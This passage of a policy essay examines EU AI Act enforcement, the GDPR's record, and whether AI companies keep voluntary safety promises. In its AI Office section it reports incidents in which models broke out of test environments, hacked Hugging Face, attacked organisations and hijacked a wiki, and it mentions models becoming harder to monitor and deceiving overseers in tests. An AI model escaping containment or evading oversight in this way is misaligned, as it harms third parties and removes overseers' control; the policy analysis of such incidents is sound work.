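The Irish regulator handled the second case. When the GDPR took effect, noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were making users accept personalised advertising as a condition of using the service. Meta said that the advertising was part of its contract with users, so it didn't need their consent. The Irish regulator's draft decision accepted this argument in principle. Other authorities objected, the EDPB overruled the Irish regulator in December 2022, and the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million the following month. Meta then relied on its own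 "legitimate interests" as the legal ground instead, and in October 2023 the EDPB ordered a ban on using that ground too.

In November 2023 Meta began asking European users to consent to personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription. A year later it added a free option with less personalised advertisements. More than five years after the GDPR took effect, users could refuse the personalised advertising they previously had to accept. The choice was less generous than noyb wanted, and Meta is still challenging the EDPB's decisions in court. But Meta is unlikely to have offered these choices without the regulation, and a company that only wanted to look compliant would have kept its first legal argument.

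Both changes depended on someone willing to pursue a case. noyb attributes almost 40 percent of the fines imposed up to 2023, €1.69 billion of €4.29 billion, to its own cases. The two biggest of these cases, both against Meta, led to nearly €1.6 billion in fines, and in both the EDPB had to intervene before Ireland imposed the fine. Waldman is probably right about what most companies usually do, but the regulation's defenders are right about what happens when a determined complainant reaches a regulator or court that will examine the product itself.

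### Loosening the regulation

The EU is now considering whether to relax the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. Supporters say it would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The most disputed change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that data which could identify someone would not always count as personal. Data protection authorities and most member states objected strongly.

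The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. They kept the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but would make it easier to use personal data, including some sensitive data, to train AI models. They would also stop requiring consent for cookies that a site uses to provide a service, measure its audience or keep a device secure. The European Parliament has yet to settle its position, so the final text may differ.

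Removing banners for harmless cookies would be an improvement and would not weaken protection. Other parts of the package are more contentious. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the member states have retreated from simplification. A study for the European Trade Union Institute, included in German news coverage collected under the heading *Digitaler Omnibus*, concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' rights over their data. Uber drivers, for example, have used the right to see their data to defend their rights at work. Companies may see this right as paperwork, but it can be the only way for outsiders to learn how a company's software treats people.

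### What carries over to AI safety

The GDPR worked best where an outsider could see a breach. A regulator can check in a minute whether a banner has a "Reject all" button, and Google could fix the problem in a few months. Some AI duties are similarly easy to check, such as publishing a safety framework or giving an independent evaluator access to a model. Whether a model could help someone make a weapon is harder to establish, more like the question of what Google did with location data, which took Ireland more than six years. An AI developer would have replaced the model many times in that period.

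Regulators can be quicker when the law lets them act before a full investigation. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned about four weeks later with an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI had no European base at the time, so Italy did not have to defer to a lead authority in another country. An AI safety law might copy both features by letting a regulator suspend a model before finishing its investigation, and by not sending every case to the country where the developer chooses to settle.

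Complaints would work less well for enforcing AI safety law than for enforcing the GDPR. Almost everyone has some personal data that a company has mishandled, and groups such as noyb can bring cases on their behalf. A model with a dangerous ability may injure nobody until it injures many people at once, so there would be no complainants to start a case in time. Inspectors and employees would have to do so instead.

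The largest difference between the GDPR and AI safety law is how easily their effects can be measured. Johnson and colleagues could detect a 15 percent change within a week because they had tens of thousands of websites and each used many vendors. Catastrophic harm from AI is rare, and a successful law would keep it that way. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and that a good law halves it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is then about 90 percent without the law and 95 percent with it. After ten years without a catastrophe, legislators could therefore claim success whether or not their law had reduced the risk.

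Regulators would have to count lesser events instead, such as thefts of a model, failed safeguards, or tests in which a model tried to deceive its overseers. The GDPR's 72-hour rule for data leaks is a useful precedent for making companies report such events. But stolen personal data tends to turn up for sale even if the company doesn't report the theft, while an unreported AI incident would often leave no such evidence.

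## What does the EU AI Act require of AI companies in practice?

What the EU AI Act requires of a company depends on what the company makes and on the date. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 but applies in stages, unlike the GDPR, whose duties all took effect on one day in 2018. In July 2026, the EU postponed two of those stages.

The Act regulates AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Other rules cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and be built into many products. Developers of the most advanced of these have extra duties because their models may pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

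The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* and from WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes |
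| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or of children |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, exams and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the last two dates, which had been 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted it because it passed through several steps. The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. They signed it on 8 July, its official date, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's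 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first high-risk rules would have started.

### From a goal to a CE mark

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. From December 2027, the Act will require the company to manage the software's risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, let a human oversee it, and make it appropriately accurate. The Act states these requirements as goals and doesn't define "appropriate", so an engineer couldn't test whether the software meets that standard.

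Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies made up of national standards organisations, write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product following it meets the matching legal requirement. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show by other means that it meets the requirement.

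The company next carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the product against the requirements. For hiring software and most other stand-alone high-risk uses, the company does this itself by reviewing its own documents and quality controls. An outside body must be involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. The company then signs a declaration that the product complies, registers the product in an EU database, and puts the CE mark on it, which also appears on toys and kettles. A buyer could easily mistake the mark for official approval, though no official has to see the product first.

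The AI Act covers far more than New York's law on hiring algorithms, which requires an independent audit of only one number, but the Act mostly lets companies check themselves. It does more than the New York law to stop employers from avoiding it by classifying their software as exempt. A company can decide that its software isn't high-risk if, for example, it only does a narrow clerical task, but the company has to write down its reasons, and it can't use the exemption if the software profiles people. Software that ranks applicants on their personal qualities would normally count as profiling.

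After a product is sold, national authorities can demand the company's documents, test the product, order it off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. That threat could make companies assess themselves honestly, but only where such an authority exists. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint theirs, but by March 2026 only eight of 27 had told the Commission whom to contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on a European Parliament briefing.

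### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Act requires a company to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify whose judgement counts. In practice the company judges first, though a standard might limit which risks it can accept.

Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects 12 percent of qualified women and 8 percent of qualified men. A standard can specify how to measure the gap, but whether four percentage points is tolerable depends on what applicants are owed, which no one can determine from statistics.

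In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford examined who would settle the hard questions. The standards bodies could decide them, although nobody elected these bodies and their technical meetings tend to exclude the public. Or they could write down only what everyone already agrees on, which Laux and colleagues found one large standards body had usually done in the past. The hard questions would then pass to the companies, and the finished standard could give a "false sense of safety".

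They recommend a third option, in which standards require minimum tests and public reporting, and people closer to each use decide what to accept. An employer or a works council could then refuse software with a four-point gap. This helps only if those people have some power to refuse. Reading the report would not get a rejected applicant the job, though it might support a discrimination claim.

In another article, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, the same three scholars object that the EU treats AI as trustworthy once experts find its risks acceptable. People also ask who made the decision and whether they can challenge it, a concern close to Gilad Abiri's point about legitimacy.

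The American employers Lauren Edelman studied took decades to persuade courts that their own procedures amounted to compliance. The AI Act builds similar deference into the law from the start, because company engineers help write the standards and authorities must presume that meeting them is enough to comply. One safeguard is that the Commission must assess a standard before listing it.

### Late standards and two readings of the delay

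The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and wanted them by the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date and then a later target of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, so companies that must comply in December 2027 still lacked most of the standards meant to explain how.

Regulation 2026/1744 attributes the postponement partly to delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. Its second recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles, states that these delays made the burden on companies heavier than the EU had expected.

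On one reading, the delay proves that the high-risk rules were symbolic. European politicians took credit in 2024 for the world's first comprehensive AI law, then postponed its largest block of duties just before anyone had to obey them. Newig's test depends on what lawmakers could foresee. When they voted, they knew that the duties depended on unfinished standards and that even the original timetable left companies only 15 months to apply them. Until December 2027, someone denied a loan by high-risk software has none of the protection that the law announced and must rely on older laws.

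The other reading is that the EU postponed the rules to avoid repeating the problem with section 112 of the US Clean Air Act, which went mostly unused because it demanded what the regulator could not carry out. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and in most countries there might have been no inspector to correct it. Large firms could have paid lawyers for a better guess. The new dates are also fixed. The Commission first proposed starting the rules once standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final regulation dropped the link to standards, so CEN and CENELEC can't postpone the law again merely by being late.

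Some critics reject both readings. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they allowed more time without fixing the rules. People who want a stricter Act could make a similar complaint.

The official reason for the delay is true but incomplete. The second reading explains the new dates better than the first, but it doesn't explain everything in the regulation. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The regulation now requires them only to take measures that support this understanding, on the ground that the stricter duty burdened small firms. It also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so fewer systems count as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes,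 concludes that the EU rolled back nothing already in force, but the staff training duty is an exception.

The EU had some control over the problem of late standards, because the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards don't arrive. If neither standards nor specifications are ready by the end of 2027, and the EU postpones the rules a second time, the first reading will be much harder to dismiss.

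### The code for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models depend less on standards, because the EU had a substitute for them ready. Developers of such models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. If a model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Its developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

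A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. When the Commission first released the names in the summer of 2025, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

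Under the safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework that must always cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, it defines measurable levels of capability and decides which would be unacceptable without further safeguards. Before release, it tests the model, compares the results with those levels and adds a margin for error. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. It then sends the Commission a report explaining the decision.

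Unlike SB 53, the Code sets some minimum content for the framework, so a company can't choose to leave out biological weapons. But the company still sets its own risk limit. Suppose 10 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task without help, and 25 in 100 can with a certain model. A company whose limit is a doubling of the success rate must add safeguards before releasing the model, while one whose limit is a tripling could release it as is. Both might be following the Code, provided each can justify its limit to the Commission.

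The Code also asks for tests by independent outsiders, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it would be easy to abuse, since a company that starts looking late or offers poor access is less likely to find anyone.

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act makes the uncertainty about systemic risk permanent rather than resolving it, as a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". The two companies in the example show what that flexibility allows. It also lets the Commission reject an argument that looks weak in light of new evidence, without waiting for a new law.

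Signing the Code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. Under the Act, only harmonised standards do that, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. Until one does, a developer can use the Code to show how it complies, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing still has practical benefits. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code, and it can take their commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that hasn't signed has to explain to the Commission how else it intends to comply.

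A signature does not create a presumption of compliance, which is a strength. If a signature were enough to prove compliance, the Commission would be like the judge in *Leopold v. Baccarat*, who accepted a complaints procedure because it existed. The Commission can instead accept that a company has a good framework and still ask whether the model is safe.

### What the AI Office has done since August

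The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, whereas under the GDPR most complaints about American platforms went to the Irish regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

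The European Commission planned to use its formal powers only where talks with companies failed. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first choice and adds that, in one important way, "nothing changes in August". Starting with talks makes some sense, because officials learn about the models in them. But the earlier, purely voluntary period showed the limits of this approach. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and got it only in June.

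On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. He contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" supervision of the year before. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

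Two incidents that became public in July gave the office its first hard cases. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked about such incidents on 11 September, said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and raised the possibility of a model recall. He also called the Act "fully enforced", which was not really accurate because the high-risk rules were more than a year from taking effect.

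In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office was asking leading developers, among other things, whether they test models in environments the models can't escape. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

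In early December, the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers.

This is fast compared with the GDPR, under which the Irish regulator took more than six years to decide the Google location case. One would not expect a purely symbolic law to lead to formal questions within three weeks of the Commission gaining the power to ask them, and a possible case within five months. But a request for information changes a company's conduct only if the company fears further action, and so far the Commission has neither fined OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents nor restricted their models.

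How much enforcement follows may depend on staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect, about one for each company that received the August requests. Agence Europe gives a similar figure, with 40 of the whole office's 140 staff working on AI safety. Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger enforcement, wants at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030, Lawfare reports. The EU is expanding the office, according to Fortune (2026), and an EU implementing regulation lets the Commission appoint outside experts to run evaluations. A staff of 36 could probably investigate two companies thoroughly, but it could not check every framework and model report from 30.

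### The incident that may not count as one

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. The Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents promptly to the AI Office, but it is less clear whether they had to report this breach, because of how the Act defines a serious incident.

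The definition, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI system is roughly a finished product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component inside it. The reporting duty falls on model developers, but the definition mentions only systems. Recital 115 shows that lawmakers meant to include incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles leave out.

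The Commission has tried to cover the gap without changing the Act. Its draft guidance of September 2025 on serious incidents covered only high-risk systems, not models. The Code of Practice does more, by setting deadlines for a first report according to the kind of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The cybersecurity category matters most here because the Act's own list omits it. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission later published a reporting form and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

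The Code can't amend the Act, though. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that it only has to report what the narrower definition covers, and a court might agree.

Incidents without measurable harm are another problem. OpenAI has filed an EU report about its own agents hijacking a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody showed that the agents had stolen or damaged anything of consequence, and the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that merely behaves in a way nobody intended. Yet such near misses are the lesser events that a regulator most needs to count. It is encouraging that OpenAI filed a report anyway, though the Commission was already watching closely.

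A third difficulty is that the developer's duties apply to models on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model that it never released. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model's release, and lawyers Constantin cites doubt that the Act covers these incidents at all.

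The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting, although nobody meant to test the models there. OpenAI's flagship model was also involved, so the company can't base its whole defence on the other model being unreleased. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Courts have yet to rule on any of this. If the lawyers are right, the Act's duties on the most dangerous models begin only after the stage at which these models did their damage.

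### The main duties and the four questions

The four questions for telling substantive duties from symbolic ones give different answers for different parts of the Act.

| Duty | Does it limit the risk? | Can outsiders check? | Consequences of a breach | Staff and powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Yes, for the named practices | Often | Fines up to 7% of turnover | Mostly national authorities, many set up late |
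| High-risk requirements (from December 2027) | Partly: the company first judges what is acceptable | Authorities can, usually after sale | Fines up to 3%, withdrawal | National authorities |
| Documents for general-purpose models | No | The AI Office can | Fines up to 3% | AI Office |
| Systemic-risk duties | Partly: the company proposes the limit | The AI Office can, with access to the model | Fines up to 3%, restriction or recall | Strong powers, about 40 safety staff |
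| Incident reports | No | Only if the incident comes to light | Fines up to 3% | AI Office |

The Act's bans come closest to substantive safety requirements. With the new ban on "nudification" apps, for example, an inspector can download the app and try it. The ban covers tools made for this purpose, and also general tools that can be made to produce such images repeatedly when the developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. People will argue about which precautions are reasonable, but anyone can test what the product does.

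Other bans are narrower than they sound. Woodrow Hartzog wanted to outlaw emotion recognition, predictive policing and face recognition in public. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the EU bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, and bans live face recognition in public only when the police use it, with some exceptions. One could judge the bans as Teufel and colleagues judged the ozone law, by counting the products that companies withdrew or never launched because of them, and a ban on something hardly anyone was selling would score low.

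The systemic-risk duties are the hardest to classify. They are stronger on paper than SB 53, since the Commission can inspect the model itself and take it off the market, but in practice they depend on companies' own tests and limits. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three campaign groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' declarations about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify information such as the computing power a company used and its test results.

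The AI Office would use new staff better by rerunning a few of each developer's tests every year, without announcing which, than by reading more frameworks. Companies would then have reason to make all of their results accurate. The office already has the legal power to get access to the models.

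## Do AI companies keep voluntary safety promises?

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties it explains are law. Most of the safety promises AI companies have made to governments are not backed by any such law. Companies agreed to eight commitments with the White House in 2023, promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to set limits on the risks of their models, and signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. They have mostly kept the promises that required little of them or suited their business. Promises that could stop a company from releasing a model have usually been too vague to test, and several companies have loosened theirs as their models became more capable.

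### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Finally, they promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on each model, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

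In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, which they drew from the wording of the eight commitments. For example, the promise about model weights became three questions, on the company's security practices, its insider threat detection programme, and its limits on which staff could access the weights. A company earned a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers independently scored each company on each question, and the whole team settled disagreements.

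The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The individual scores support the lower figure. Three companies earned two of the three points, and the two others that scored above zero can only have earned one each, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points.

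Some of these scores reflect the rubric more than the companies' conduct. Low scores for protecting model weights can mislead because a few signatories mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect. The labelling average of 92 percent was inflated, since many companies earned full marks because they made no images or sound to label. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a clear arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only ones to show that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse, enough resources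 or authority to act.

### What a score for disclosure can show

A company earned a point in this study if the researchers found a company document describing the right kind of action, regardless of how well the company did it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a company with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it in detail.

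The risk of theft only partly excuses companies for saying nothing about their model weights. On each of the three questions about weights, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed something without making theft easier.

Readers also can't tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything, because the study has no scores from before 2023 and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, although both groups had at least 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments, which would mean the White House began with the companies that had the least to change.

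The study is most convincing about how hard the promises were to check. The two scorers read the same material but disagreed on nearly a quarter of the answers, partly because phrases such as "advancing privacy" were so loose. The scope was also odd. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader had no commitments to keep. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

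The White House also created no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and apply only to companies for which they make sense. They also suggest that each company report publicly after six months on what it has done. These reports would be most useful if they separated new practices from existing ones.

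### A safety framework by February 2025

The promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were stricter. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The British government published the text online as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

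A promise not to deploy a model resembles the release ban in California's vetoed SB 1047. But under the Seoul commitments, each company set its own thresholds, and no government could penalise it for crossing them.

Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten were original signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The other six original signatories, among them IBM, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, were not on the list.

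The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors AI companies, reviewed the signatories just after the deadline and found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. That is a demanding test, which Meta failed despite having published a framework. xAI had published a draft, and Mistral had published nothing that METR counted.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has kept a voluntary safety promise, as a dispute about Google shows. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its safety documents some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the promise it made in Seoul to be transparent. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Whether it broke the promise depends partly on whether giving the public an "experimental"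 model counts as deploying it, and the commitments didn't say who should decide.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the twelve published frameworks in more detail. Their organisation, SaferAI, rated each one on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, measures and responds to risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Many elements were missing or lacked detail, and the commitments were often so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response was adequate, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its promises.

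The last point limits any judgment of whether companies have kept their Seoul commitments, because nobody can confirm that a company has kept a promise if nobody can detect a breach. It also matters for legislation, since California now requires large developers to publish such safety frameworks.

Still, a framework can change what a company does. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection for the model's weights and extra filters to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold in its framework, but it could no longer rule this out, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. It might have added some of them without a framework. But the framework had specified them in advance, so outsiders could compare the release with what the framework required.

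### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would announce any such change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Google's February 2025 revision described its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if other developers adopted them.

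Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when it removed its unilateral commitment to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind its own requirements. That commitment had been part of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders will review. It would still delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

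The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that some of the strictest safeguards were probably beyond any single company, that testing had not produced clear enough evidence of danger to persuade others to act, and that policymakers in Washington had become hostile to regulation.

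The first of these arguments fairly describes the race in which each company does better by skipping tests whatever its rival does. If a company keeps a promise that slows it down, it may lose its lead without making anyone safer. But Anthropic could have foreseen most of this in 2023, when it already had strong competitors. Customers, employees and officials who valued the original promise presumably thought it would apply even when competition made it hard to keep. Dropping the promise also makes other companies' promises less believable, since a rival that might have waited for Anthropic can no longer expect Anthropic to wait.

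Anthropic replaced a limit on its conduct with procedural duties. The reports could still be useful, particularly if the outside reviewers publish their findings, but the new duties don't require the company to hold back a model that fails.

According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the leading developers consider a coordinated pause, warning that AI systems might soon be able to design their successors. The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping its unilateral promise, but it committed the company to little, because Anthropic would have to stop only if its competitors agreed to stop too.

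On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February change and, in the statement, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

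Some of the signatories were safety researchers, while others want AI development to go faster, so their signatures don't show a shared view of what Anthropic should have done. Anthropic is also an awkward target, because it had made a stricter promise than most of its competitors, and companies that never promised to pause had nothing comparable to withdraw. If critics punish only companies that promise and then retreat, the next company will be safest promising very little. It would be better to compare what each company does now, and to count a withdrawn promise as one piece of evidence about how reliable its other promises are.

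### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

Trump published the accord on Truth Social as one page of text and one of signatures. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee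 receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. It mentions that the measures might eventually belong in law, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presents it as proof that the companies are taking responsibility for safety.

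The circumstances resemble those in which Newig expects symbolic laws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On the day of the signing, Trump repeated his support for building more data centres quickly.

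The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
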